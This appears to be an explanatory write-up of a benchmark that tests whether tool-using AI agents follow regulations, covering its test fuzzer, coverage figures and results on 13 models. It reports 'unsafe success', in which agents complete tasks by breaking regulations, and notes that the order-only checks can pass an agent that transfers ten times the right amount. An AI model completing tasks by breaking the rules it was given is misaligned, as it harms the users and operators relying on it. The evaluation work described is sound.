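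This fuzzer generates varied tests in advance, without feedback from the system under test, so it isn't behaviour-guided. Song and colleagues measured variety as the share of possible tool pairs that appeared consecutively in the tests. For banking, the fuzzer's 40 sequences covered 85.6 per cent of the pairs, while 40 sequences from GPT-5-mini, prompted for diversity, covered 23.4 per cent. (The paper's text gives these figures for healthcare, but its table lists 42.6 and 28.4 per cent there.) For the smart home, the figures were 63.3 and 30.1 per cent.

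The researchers tested 13 models on the finished benchmark, which contains 240 tasks. One rule checks whether the model's program reached the right final state, and the formulas check whether it obeyed the regulations on the way. This separates ordinary failures from "unsafe success", in which the model completes the task by breaking a regulation. In the smart home, GPT-5 completed 75 per cent of the tasks safely when the request listed the steps, but 28 per cent when the request described only the goal. A tester who used only step-by-step requests would have missed most of these failures.

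The oracle gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong if the formulas are wrong or incomplete. People accepted 73.9 per cent of the rules that the language model extracted, so without this review about a quarter of the rules would have been unsuitable. The formulas also check only the order of the calls, so an agent that verifies the user and then transfers ten times the right amount still satisfies the verification rule. Checking the final state would catch that error in a prepared task, where the correct amount is known, but not in a task that a fuzzer had mutated without updating the expected result.
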